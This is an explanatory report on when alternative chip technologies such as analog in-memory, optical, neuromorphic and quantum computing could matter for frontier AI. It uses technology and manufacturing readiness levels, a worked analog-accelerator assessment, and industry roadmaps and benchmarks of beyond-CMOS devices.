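# When alternative computing paradigms could matter for frontier AI

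## What are the alternatives to today's AI chips, and when would one matter?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, run almost entirely on digital silicon chips. Nearly all of these chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a transistor technology that the industry has refined for half a century. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do thousands of calculations in parallel. The rest are mainly accelerators, chips specialised for one kind of work, such as Google's TPU.

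Alternative computing paradigms differ from digital CMOS in their physics, number format or architecture. Researchers have built machines that compute with light, the electrical conductance of memory cells, imitation nerve impulses or quantum states. Several of these ideas are older than the GPU, but as of late 2026 none of these paradigms does a noticeable share of the computing for frontier AI. Whether and when one will depends first on what GPUs do well and where they fall short.

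### How a GPU runs a model

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. To process text, the chip turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table after another. This is matrix multiplication, and it consists of a vast number of identical steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of the steps do not depend on one another, so a chip with many small arithmetic units can do many of them at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia, the dominant maker, built matrix multiplication into its hardware. Since 2017 its data-centre GPUs have contained "Tensor Cores". Each first-generation core multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one clock cycle, which took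 64 multiply-and-add steps.

Today's AI chips store numbers digitally, as fixed-length strings of bits. Shorter strings are less exact but take up less memory and are faster to process. Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and for training at the major labs, and Nvidia's chips have handled 4-bit formats directly since 2024. This tolerance matters because many of the alternatives to today's chips calculate only approximately.

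Besides doing arithmetic, an AI chip has to fetch the model's weights from stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can load only 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It must therefore do roughly 300 operations for every byte it loads to keep all its arithmetic units busy.

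At 16 bits per number, each weight in the table takes up 2 bytes. Multiplying one token's list by the table takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does about one operation per byte it loads. If it handles B tokens together, it loads the table once and uses it B times, which gives about B operations per byte. An H100 keeps its arithmetic units busy when it handles 300 or more tokens together, but with a single token it uses only about 0.3% of them.

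Training, the process that produces a model from data, easily clears this bar. The chips run large blocks of text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, adjust every weight slightly and repeat. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run took around 10^26 operations, which would take one H100 about 3,000 years at full speed. Inference means running the finished model for users, with its weights fixed. An ordinary chatbot reply takes something like 100 trillion operations, so a training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

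GPUs are poorly suited to inference. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) splits inference into two phases. In "prefill", the chip reads the whole prompt at once, much as in training. In "decode", it writes the reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Operators can group many users' requests so that the chip loads the weights only once per step for the whole group. But each conversation also has its own stored record of earlier tokens, which grows with the conversation and can't be shared with other requests. Memory speed therefore limits decode, and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

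The gap between GPUs' arithmetic speed and their memory bandwidth is growing. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues, using data through 2025, find that 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 years. A new machine that only multiplies faster would therefore be competing with GPUs on what they improve fastest.

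### The scale of today's hardware

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips in peak 8-bit operations. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Five frontier developers used well under half of them. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

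Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at that date and that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. GPUs draw only about 40% of a site's power. Servers, networking, cooling and conversion losses take the rest, which limits how much a better processor could save by itself. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

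Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together plan to spend as much as $828 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Most of what they are buying is digital CMOS chips and the buildings, power supplies and cooling that go with them.

### What each alternative would replace

The proposals differ in how much of today's AI hardware they would replace. Some would replace the transistor, some the method of computing, and some only the links between chips.

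Optical links are the least disruptive alternative. Copper wires lose more of an electrical signal as data rates and distances increase, so data centres already use optical fibre for longer links. Newer designs convert the electrical signal to light beside the processor or inside its package. The GPU still does all the arithmetic, and its programs need not change.

Carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide, would replace silicon in a transistor's channel, the strip that carries current when the switch is on. Transistors made this way are one example of a beyond-CMOS device, a switch or memory cell that works differently from the silicon transistor. Chip designers could keep digital logic and most existing software, but manufacturers would have to learn to work with a new material.

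Superconducting logic also replaces the transistor but still computes digitally. Its circuits have no electrical resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero, and they switch very fast using very little energy. However, the whole computer must be refrigerated, and little dense memory works at such low temperatures.

Analog in-memory computing aims to reduce the traffic between memory and processor by doing the multiplication inside the memory. Engineers store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell in a grid and apply the inputs as voltages to the rows. Each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along the columns, so the grid multiplies the input vector by the weight matrix without moving the weights. However, analog values drift, cells vary, and converting to and from digital numbers uses energy. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power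 Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists variability and the difficulty of adding new memory materials to a standard CMOS process among the unresolved problems.

An optical processor does the same multiplication with light. It encodes the inputs in the brightness of beams and dims each beam in proportion to a weight, and a detector sums the light that arrives. Different colours can pass through the same component at once, so one device can do several calculations in parallel. However, GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a survey from a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, notes that the light has wavelengths of around a micrometre. Optical parts are therefore unlikely ever to shrink as far as transistors have.

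Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain. Their artificial neurons send short spikes to one another only in response to events, and each keeps its weights close by, so a network with little activity uses little power. Some use ordinary digital CMOS in an unusual arrangement, and others are analog. The obstacle is largely software, because spiking networks are hard to train and today's leading models do not use spikes.

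Thermodynamic or probabilistic computers use physical noise to draw random samples. A digital chip has to do work to generate artificial randomness whenever a program samples from a range of possible answers. A thermodynamic circuit uses the natural jitter of its electrons instead, and engineers set its connections so that the outcomes they want are the likely ones. This approach suits models that work by repeated sampling better than it suits the fixed multiplications of a language model.

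In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. Reversible computing instead uses circuits that keep enough information to run backwards and recover most of the energy in their signals, usually by switching more slowly. These circuits can use CMOS transistors. Today's chips are so far above Landauer's minimum that the near-term appeal is the recovered energy, and the limit itself would matter only much later.

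Quantum computers differ from today's AI chips in both the device and the method of computing. They operate on quantum states that can combine many possibilities and make them interfere, which gives very large gains on particular problems, such as factoring numbers and simulating molecules. It is unclear whether they would offer similar gains in multiplying a language model's huge tables of weights, partly because the machine would first have to load them all.

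### Component use, inference use and training use

"Matter" can mean three things for these technologies, and the dates that go with them may lie decades apart.

In component use, the paradigm becomes a part inside GPU systems, such as an optical link or a new memory cell. A large GPU maker can bring this about with one decision, and customers may hardly notice. The gain is limited to whatever the part does.

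A paradigm reaches inference use, as defined here, when it runs at least a tenth of a frontier lab's inference. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between inference and research, so a tenth of its inference at the end of the year was about 87,000 H100-equivalents, or about 95 megawatts of data centre at the same efficiency. The largest neuromorphic system that GESDA lists, Intel's Hala Point, has 1,152 chips, each with a small fraction of an H100's peak speed. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and another year of such growth would raise the threshold to around 350,000 H100-equivalents.

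Still, inference is the easier of the two processor roles. Because the weights stay fixed, it can use memory cells that wear out or lose accuracy when rewritten frequently. A new chip could also handle only part of the job, since prefill and decode often already run on different servers. The risk is that models change while the chip is in development. Ma and Patterson give the example of Cerebras and Groq, which bet about a decade ago on keeping all data in fast on-chip memory. Their chips used conventional digital CMOS, but language models soon outgrew that memory, and both firms had to add external memory.

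Training use means that labs train frontier models on the alternative processor. During training, the weights change at every step, small errors can build up, and a vast number of chips must exchange results continually for weeks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends continued, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. Most neuromorphic processors do not train models. Katti and colleagues explain that developers train the model on GPUs or other conventional hardware and then copy it to the neuromorphic processor.

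A forecast is nearly untestable if it doesn't specify the level of adoption. GESDA's five-year forecast for optical computing is headed "Photonic hardware becomes mainstream AI technology", which would arguably be true if every GPU rack used optical links. The text below the heading describes processors that run all kinds of AI models, which suggests inference, but it doesn't specify what share of the work they would do. GESDA doesn't expect photonics to replace conventional hardware in several important tasks until its 25-year horizon. An optimist and a sceptic could therefore both accept the five-year forecast while disagreeing about most of what a chip buyer wants to know.

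### Who needs a date

Chip factory owners must plan for new kinds of chips earlier than data centre owners. Large AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and their owners can fill them with whatever chip is best at the time. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build and equip, so its owner must guess early whether a production line will need lasers, new memory materials or nothing unusual.

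Power plants last longest, and a nuclear reactor that opens in the 2030s would outlast many generations of chips. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that conditional agreements between data-centre operators and developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. Investors in these reactors would like to know whether inference will need a tenth of today's power per reply by the 2030s, though Ostrovsky points out that growth in models and in customers has so far outweighed every gain in efficiency.

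Some AI rules are hard to apply to analog chips because they count digital operations. American export controls score chips largely by "total processing performance", their operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. An analog grid multiplies a whole table of numbers in one physical step, with no fixed bit length, and performs no floating-point operations in the strict sense. Regulators could convert its work into the digital operations that would give the same result, but they would have to agree on a method.

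How urgently the rules need rewriting depends on how the alternative hardware is used. If it is only a component in a GPU system, the GPUs still do the computation that the rules count, so both the export rules and the training threshold keep working. Using it for inference would weaken the export rules first, since a country could serve models at scale on chips that score low or have no score. The training threshold would fail only if the hardware were used for training, so if that is much further off, the export rules need rewriting first.

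## How is a chip technology's readiness measured?

An estimate of when an alternative to the GPU could be used as a component, for inference, or for training has to start from how mature the technology is now. Company announcements are a poor guide, because "working chip" can mean a few cells on a laboratory bench or a product that customers have used for years. Engineers and government buyers instead use two numbered scales, one for whether a technology works and one for whether a factory can make it.

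### Technology readiness levels

A technology readiness level (TRL) records the hardest test that a technology has passed. At each higher level, the tested object is closer to the final product and the test conditions are closer to real use. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first TRL scale, with seven levels, in 1974. The agency adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s, which then spread through industry and other parts of government.

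The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) lists the evidence required for each of nine readiness levels. The table groups these levels and adds an invented chip example to each group.

| TRL | Evidence required | Example from chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Published research establishes a principle, and someone proposes a use for it | Physicists find a material that keeps whatever resistance a voltage pulse gives it, and suggest storing a model's weights in it |
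| 3 | Laboratory tests confirm the critical function | A single cell multiplies a voltage by its stored conductance, as theory predicts |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in a laboratory, in rough form | A small grid of cells, wired to bench instruments, recognises handwritten digits |
| 5–6 | Components, and then a near-final prototype, work in realistic conditions | A test chip runs part of a language model at server temperatures, and later a prototype card runs a whole one |
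| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | Prototype servers answer some live requests in a data centre |
| 8 | The final product passes its tests | The production version passes its checks for heat, ageing and errors |
| 9 | The final product proves itself in use | Customers rely on it every day |

Levels 5 and 6 require testing in a "relevant environment", which GAO defines as a setting that simulates the most important and most stressful aspects of real use. For an inference chip, that would mean high temperatures, round-the-clock operation and a model of realistic size. GAO normally wants a technology to reach level 7 before anyone builds it into a larger system. It accepts level 6 where a real-world test is impractical, as in space, but that exception would be hard to justify for a data-centre chip.

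### Manufacturing readiness levels

A technology can reach TRL 9 with a single copy, and NASA often builds only one of a spacecraft. A frontier lab that moved a tenth of its inference to a new chip would need tens of thousands or more. The second scale, manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs), covers the problem of producing a technology in volume. GAO's *Best Practices* (2010) describes how American weapon programmes often ran into trouble as they moved into production, and how a joint group from the military and industry developed MRLs to assess the risks.

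The US Department of Defense publishes the assessment criteria in a deskbook. DSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centres, announced the latest edition in May 2025. GAO's guide reprints the ten levels from the 2018 edition.

| MRL | Evidence required | Example from chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Studies, and then laboratory experiments, show that a way of making the product is feasible | A university team deposits the new memory material on a piece of silicon |
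| 4 | A laboratory can make the technology, and its developers know the main cost drivers | A research clean room makes small working grids |
| 5–7 | Prototype parts, and then whole prototypes, come from increasingly factory-like conditions | A commercial chip factory makes test wafers on its normal tools and records the yield |
| 8 | A pilot line works and is ready for low-rate production | The factory makes small batches with a fixed recipe |
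| 9 | Low-rate production meets its quality and cost targets | Early customers receive regular shipments |
| 10 | Full-rate production meets its targets | The factory ships millions of chips a year |

Volume production, meaning steady output at commercial yield and cost, corresponds to MRL 10. Each MRL requires a minimum TRL: TRL 4 for MRL 4, TRL 7 or 8 for MRL 8, and TRL 9 for MRL 10. According to GAO, this is because manufacturing processes cannot mature until the technology and the design stop changing.

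New materials often run into problems at the middle levels of the manufacturing readiness scale. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) warns that a new memory device must keep its properties through the high temperatures and corrosive chemicals of chip-making. A memory cell that works well in a university clean room may not survive the remaining steps in a commercial factory.

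### How a formal assessment works

GAO divides an assessment into five steps: planning it and choosing a team, identifying the critical technologies, rating them, writing a report and acting on the findings. It recommends a team of three to five experts independent of the project.

The project's managers break the product into parts and list the critical technologies, and the experts check the list. A part is critical if it is new, or used in a new way, and the product needs it to meet its performance targets on budget and on time. Familiar technologies are easy to miss. GAO found that the US Army failed to list all the critical technologies of its Crusader howitzer, partly because it had worked with some of them for years. A part that is mature in one setting may be immature in another, so the team has to ask whether the new product changes its form, its function or its surroundings.

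The team then rates each critical technology separately. It checks what the developers tested, under what conditions, and whether they repeated the test often enough for the results to be statistically significant. If the evidence falls short, the team can ask for more or decline to give a rating. If it rates several technologies as a group, the group gets the lowest rating among them, and GAO rules out averaging. The report must include dissenting views. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology is changing.

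### A worked example: an analog in-memory accelerator

Suppose a company wants to sell servers that run a frontier lab's language models on analog in-memory chips that use grids of flash cells. Chip companies rarely publish formal assessments, so the levels below are judgments based on GAO's definitions. Another assessor could reasonably place most of them one level higher or lower.

**As ordinary memory, the flash cell is at TRL 9 and MRL 10.** Factories make flash cells in enormous numbers for phones and solid-state drives. The company could truthfully say its core device is already in volume production, but an assessor would leave this use of the cell off the critical list because nothing about it is new.

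Flash cells used as analog weights are at TRL 5. In a solid-state drive, a cell typically has to hold one of at most 16 distinguishable charge levels, and error-correcting codes repair the occasional misreading. Storing an 8-bit weight in a single cell requires 256 levels. The chip also adds the currents of hundreds of cells into one total, so the usual codes cannot find and repair an error in a single cell. Each cell's conductance also shifts with temperature and age. Some firms have built small analog chips for edge devices such as cameras, but a server runs far larger models around the clock at high temperatures.

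**The converters are at TRL 5.** Phones and radios have long used circuits that turn analog signals into digital numbers. An analog accelerator needs thousands of them on one chip, each small enough to serve only a few columns of the grid and using little enough power to preserve the energy savings. The converters also lose precision. If a column adds up 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights, the exact total can take 24 bits (8 + 8 for each product and 8 more for the sum). Compact converters usually output about 8 bits, so the rest is rounded away. The designers have to show that their particular model tolerates this loss.

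**The compiler is at TRL 4.** This software has to cut the model's weight tables into pieces that fit the grids, correct for drifting cells and send unsuitable steps to digital circuits. One such step is attention, in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention multiplies numbers that change with every conversation, and flash cells would wear out if the chip rewrote them that often. For software, GAO accepts a stand-alone prototype working on a synthetic problem as evidence of level 4, but it expects something close to the final configuration for level 6.

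A complete analog server is at TRL 3. Level 4 would require all the parts to run together in a laboratory, even crudely. The public case for analog servers at frontier scale rests largely on measurements of individual chips and simulations of everything else.

The accelerator as a whole is therefore at TRL 3. The average of the five ratings, 5.2, is meaningless because a customer can't use the server until its least mature part works. The ratings also show where the company should spend its money, since a crude server that ran a model from end to end could raise the overall level to 4, but a better memory cell would leave it at 3.

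Neither flash cells nor converters can rate above MRL 5 in their new role, because MRL 6 requires at least TRL 6. This limit applies even though existing factories can already make both at full rate.

The same accelerator would rate near the bottom of the scale as a training chip. Training a frontier model can update every weight around a million times, and flash cells typically wear out after roughly a hundred thousand rewrites or fewer. A training version would probably need a different memory cell.

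### What the scales leave out

The levels put stages of readiness in order but don't measure the distance between them. GAO calls the manufacturing scale a "non-linear ordinal scale". iNEMI's *Common Definitions of Manufacturing and Technology Readiness Levels* (2023), from a consortium of electronics manufacturers, describes the numbers as "unimportant" and a matter of convenience. Going from 3 to 4 may take one graduate student a year, while going from 7 to 8 may cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. To find out how long past chips took to move between levels, we have to look at their histories.

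Some agencies therefore also estimate how hard it will be to reach the next level. One method, Advancement Degree of Difficulty, covers the work required, its cost, how long it will take and how likely it is to fail. These estimates are more useful for forecasting than the level itself, but harder to check.

The same technology readiness level (TRL) can stand for different achievements. At TRL 5, NASA expects a demonstration in simulated operating conditions, while the US Department of Transportation accepts one in a fully controlled laboratory. iNEMI's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes a rating as "a subjective, but expert, view" of maturity.

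Neither scale measures whether a product is better than its rivals. MRL 10 requires the unit cost to meet the programme's own goals, regardless of competitors' prices. A 2012 GPU would score TRL 9, and at peak production it would have scored MRL 10, but no lab would train a frontier model on it today. Rivals also improve while a new technology matures. If the analog server took six years to get from TRL 3 to TRL 9, GPUs would become about 18 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic in the meantime, at the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

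Technology readiness levels also leave out whether buyers are willing to adopt a technology. *TMaF Overview* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, adds a "Transition Confidence Level" for whether procurement partners accept the technology and a scale for how ready the requirements are. For an AI chip, the equivalent question would be whether any large lab has agreed to move real work to it.

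In 2006 a group at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a system readiness level to also measure how well a system's parts fit together. It combines the TRL of each part with a separate rating for each connection between parts. GAO reports that several programmes have used it successfully, but that it has a much shorter record than the TRL. The method suits a machine like the analog server, where most of the uncertainty is about the connections.

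Researchers at Germany's Jülich research centre proposed a separate scale for quantum computing. It also has nine levels, but they track progress on problems particular to quantum machines. The middle levels separate small processors without error correction from those with it, and the top level requires quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones on specific problems. Customers already rent quantum processors over the internet, so a generous assessor could rate them near TRL 9 as research instruments, but most would be around the middle of the Jülich scale. A top level that requires outperforming ordinary computers would also suit optical and analog processors.

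### Do the levels predict anything?

The best-known evidence comes from a 1999 GAO study that compared the maturity of several products' new technologies at the start of development with what happened afterwards.

| Product | TRLs at the start | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche military helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour munition | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
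| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The two products with immature technology ran far over budget and schedule, while the other two finished on budget and on time. However, these are only four cases, and the immature technologies were all in weapons while the mature ones were in commercial products. GAO notes that changes in scope, funding and pace also contributed to the Comanche's overruns. The weapon with the lower starting TRLs overran less than the other. The evidence supports a rough line between mature and immature technology around TRL 6, but not predicting overruns from each individual level.

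Later programmes with immature technologies also ran into trouble. The US Army had spent five years and $12 billion on Future Combat Systems, a set of 14 weapon systems and an information network, when GAO found that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme ended in 2011, though GAO also blames its cost, the Army's strategy and weak oversight. An American weather satellite programme began with only one of its 14 critical technologies mature, and its costs rose and its schedule slipped. Further tests then showed that one technology was less mature than its developers had thought, so a rating can fall after more testing.

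Broader reviews find that immature technology is one of several causes of trouble. In 2011 GAO linked poor results in weapon programmes to immature technology, but also to changing requirements, growing software and too little attention to reliability. A 2020 GAO review covered practices such as testing a complete prototype before the final design review. For one of these practices, schedules grew by 10% in programmes that followed it and 50% in those that did not. For another, the figures were 13% and 43%. The comparison concerns engineering practices more than TRLs, and well-run programmes may be more likely both to follow the practices and to stay on schedule. Still, a complete prototype is roughly what separates TRL 6 or 7 from the levels below.

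The people who assign readiness levels often have a reason to rate a technology highly. GAO warns that contractors tend to be too optimistic before they win a contract, and that managers may accept immature technology because its promised performance helps them get funding. Under the lowest-level rule, leaving immature parts off the list of critical parts can also raise the rating. GAO found that the Navy had understated the risk of its $126 billion Columbia-class submarine programme by leaving several technologies off its list. An analog chip company could similarly raise its rating from 3 to 5 by assessing the cell and the converters but leaving out the compiler and the server.

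These findings all come from products that already had a buyer, so they measure overruns and delays. A new AI chip usually has no guaranteed customer and can fail outright if a better GPU arrives first. For the analog server, TRL 3 is a good reason to doubt a promise of large-scale deployment within a year or two, but it does not show whether the wait would be five years or twenty.

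## What do the industry roadmaps say about successors to CMOS?

Readiness levels don't measure how good CMOS will be by the time an alternative is ready. The chip industry has published shared expectations for silicon since the 1990s, and later added its possible successors.

### A shared timetable for chip-makers

According to IRDS, the group that publishes the current roadmap, the American semiconductor industry decided in 1991 to write a national roadmap covering every aspect of chip-making, and the first edition came out in 1992. Because chip-making had spread to other regions, experts from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States produced an international version, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), from 1998 to 2015.

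The roadmap exists because no company makes a chip alone. A factory that moves to smaller transistors needs new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings and measuring instruments at about the same time, and each supplier needs years to develop its product. If one of these is late, the others are of little use. The ITRS gave suppliers and researchers a common timetable reaching 15 years ahead. Its tables listed the dimensions and electrical properties that chips would need each year, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory.

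*Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) gives an example from the late 1990s, when the insulating layer under each transistor's gate was becoming so thin that current leaked through it. The trend would have left almost no insulator soon after 2000. The ITRS experts set goals for rebuilding the transistor with new materials and a new structure, nanotechnology programmes supported the research, and manufacturers finished the first phase by 2011. Gargini chairs IRDS and has an interest in the roadmap's reputation, but the example explains why the mainstream chapters were often right. Companies were spending money to meet the dates in those chapters, and nobody was spending on that scale to meet a date for a successor to CMOS.

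In 2012 the ITRS committee decided to reorganise its work into seven teams. One of them, Beyond CMOS, was to study devices that are not variations on the usual transistor, such as those that use magnetism. The work soon covered communications and whole systems as well as chips, and in May 2016 it moved to the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). The IRDS keeps the ITRS's 15-year horizon.

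### How the emerging-devices group chose and scored candidates

The ITRS had a separate working group for devices that were still in the laboratory. According to Das's *ITRS Assessment and Benchmarking of Emerging Logic Devices*, the roadmap began to emphasise these devices in 2003, when its contributors expected chip-makers to need new technologies to reach the 22-nanometre generation. Ten years later, chip-makers were selling 22-nanometre chips made with CMOS.

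The group generally listed a technology only if it had peer-reviewed results from at least two research teams, or an extensive record from one. Each edition also had transition tables, which recorded the technologies that had entered or left since the last edition and the reasons. A technology could leave because it had succeeded or because research on it had stalled, and this is still true under the IRDS. STT-MRAM, a type of magnetic memory, moved to the mainstream chapter once the major factories were starting to mass-produce it, while molecular memory dropped off the list. Old editions help forecasters see which technologies have stalled, because companies and laboratories rarely announce that they have given up.

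A place on the list means that experts consider an idea worth following, not that they endorse it. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2011) is intended, according to its cover, for technology assessment only, without regard to commercial considerations. Publicity can obscure this distinction. When topological transistors, which use materials that conduct only along their edges or surfaces, joined the list, an Australian research centre made the addition a headline (Haworth, 2024, *Topological transistors added to IEEE International Roadmap*).

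Members of the group then scored each device on eight criteria, which IRDS's *Beyond CMOS* (2023) reproduces.

| Criterion | What the experts judged |
|---|---|
| Scalability | How small the device could become |
| Speed | How fast it could switch |
| Energy efficiency | How little energy it would use |
| Gain (logic) or on/off ratio (memory) | Whether its output is strong enough to drive the next device, or how clearly its two states differ |
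| Operational reliability | How dependably it would work |
| Operational temperature | Whether it would work at the temperatures of ordinary chips |
| CMOS technological compatibility | Whether factories could build it on the same wafer as CMOS |
| CMOS architectural compatibility | Whether it would fit existing circuit designs |

The scores ran from 1 (much worse than CMOS at the end of the roadmap) to 3 (much better). The experts had to assume that each device would be developed successfully, so the scores did not reflect how likely that was or how long it would take.

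The group plotted the results on spider charts, where a larger area meant a more promising device. Combining the criteria this way can hide a fatal weakness. A logic device that scored 3 on seven criteria and 1 on gain would have 22 points out of 24, compared with 16 for a device that matched CMOS on everything. But nobody could build a processor from the first device if its gain were too low to drive the next gate.

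In the last full survey, in 2013, the experts rated devices that extend CMOS above those that would replace it. Among the replacements, they slightly preferred devices that still use electric charge to those that use something else, such as magnetism. IRDS attributes the pattern partly to the strength of CMOS as a platform and partly to the lack of matching memory and wiring for the new devices.

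The group tried a simpler method at two workshops in Albuquerque in August 2014. Experts reviewed nine memory devices and fourteen logic devices, then voted once on which were most promising and again on which most needed funding. STT-MRAM, resistive memory and phase-change memory were the top three memories in the first vote. Among logic devices, the leaders included carbon nanotube transistors, tunnel transistors and nanowire transistors. STT-MRAM ranked first for promise but low for need, since it already had plenty of funding.

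Of the three leading logic candidates, only the nanowire closely resembles a device in mainstream production. Today's most advanced transistors use nanosheets, thin ribbons of silicon that the gate surrounds on all sides. These transistors are still CMOS, so the idea that reached production was the one that departed least from existing technology.

IRDS did not continue the survey after the 2015 edition. Fewer and fewer experts had voted on the less popular devices, which made those devices' scores unreliable. The 2023 chapter includes the charts as an archive, and they show opinions from 2013 and 2014.

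### Benchmarking devices that nobody has built

The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), a programme run by the American chip industry, used calculation rather than opinion to estimate how its candidate devices would perform in standard circuits. However, its investigators sometimes made very different assumptions about voltages and other conditions, so the results were hard to compare. Nikonov and Young (2012), in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, redid the estimates at Intel with one set of rules, and published their equations and code so that others could change the assumptions.

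The comparison covered thirteen alternatives to CMOS and two versions of CMOS itself, one for high performance and one for low power. Three of the alternatives were tunnel transistors, two relied on unusual properties of graphene, and eight used magnetism. All had to be usable as logic. Among other things, a device's output must be able to drive the next device and must not disturb the device's own input.

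To estimate area, the method assumes that every device is made with the same precision, 15 nanometres, which the 2011 ITRS expected for 2018. It then lays out each circuit under common spacing rules and adds up the space. Some devices need fewer parts than CMOS to do the same job. For example, a magnetic majority gate has three inputs that push on a shared piece of magnetic material, and the output follows the majority. Three such gates make a one-bit adder, which takes 28 transistors in a standard CMOS design.

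**Delay and energy of one switch.** An ordinary transistor switches the next one by charging its gate. If the gate has capacitance C, the supply voltage is V and the transistor delivers a current I, this takes a time of roughly CV/I and an energy of roughly CV². With illustrative values of 0.1 femtofarads, 0.7 volts and 0.1 milliamps, a switch takes 0.7 picoseconds and about 0.05 femtojoules. If a tunnel transistor with the same capacitance ran at half the voltage and delivered a quarter of the current, it would use a quarter of the energy but take twice as long. Engineers often compare such trade-offs by multiplying energy by delay, and by that measure the tunnel transistor would be twice as good.

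Magnetic devices need different formulas because their delay depends on how quickly a current or voltage can flip a magnet. Many also need converters, since a device with a voltage input and a magnetic output cannot directly drive another of its kind.

The researchers combined these figures into estimates for three circuits: an inverter that drives four others, a two-input NAND gate, and a 32-bit adder. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers can build any digital logic from NAND gates alone. The adder is closer to the work a processor does. In the simplest design, 32 one-bit adders pass a carry along a chain, so the last digit may have to wait for all the others, and small delays in each device add up.

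The last step is to plot energy against delay for each circuit and its CMOS version. The best devices appear near the corner where both are low.

Nikonov and Young did not expect their estimates to be accurate to better than a factor of two, and trusted the ranking more than the absolute values. They also assumed that every device would work as intended. One of the graphene devices, the BiSFET, depends on electrons and holes (the gaps that missing electrons leave) pairing up and merging into a single quantum state. Some theorists calculated that this would happen even above room temperature, others that it would happen only within a small fraction of a degree of absolute zero. The chart includes the BiSFET even though it would not work in an ordinary computer if the second group is right.

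The method also puts alternatives to CMOS at a disadvantage, because it counts only switching energy and leaves out the current that CMOS leaks while idle. Magnetic devices keep their state with the power off, so a chip made of them could shut down between tasks and restart at once, but an adder test doesn't measure this benefit. Nikonov and Young expected future chips to consist mostly of CMOS, with a few other devices in specialised roles.

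### What the benchmarks found

The 2023 IRDS chapter summarises the NRI's later results, which compare candidate devices with projected 5-nanometre CMOS. In a 32-bit arithmetic unit, the tunnel transistors have a limited advantage in energy times delay. Most other candidates are worse than CMOS on energy, delay or both. Devices based on electron spin, the property behind magnetism, tend to be slower than CMOS without saving energy.

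The tunnel transistor's advantage is its low voltage. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts on its gate for every tenfold change in current. Carrying 100,000 times more current when on than when off therefore takes at least 0.3 volts, and real designs need a margin on top. Electrons in a tunnel transistor pass through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it, so the current can change more sharply with gate voltage and the transistor can run at a lower voltage. However, it usually carries less current, which makes circuits slower. IRDS predicts that this trade-off will remain a problem for every candidate.

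Spin signals often travel more slowly than electric charge, so spin devices lose time in the connections as well as in the switches.

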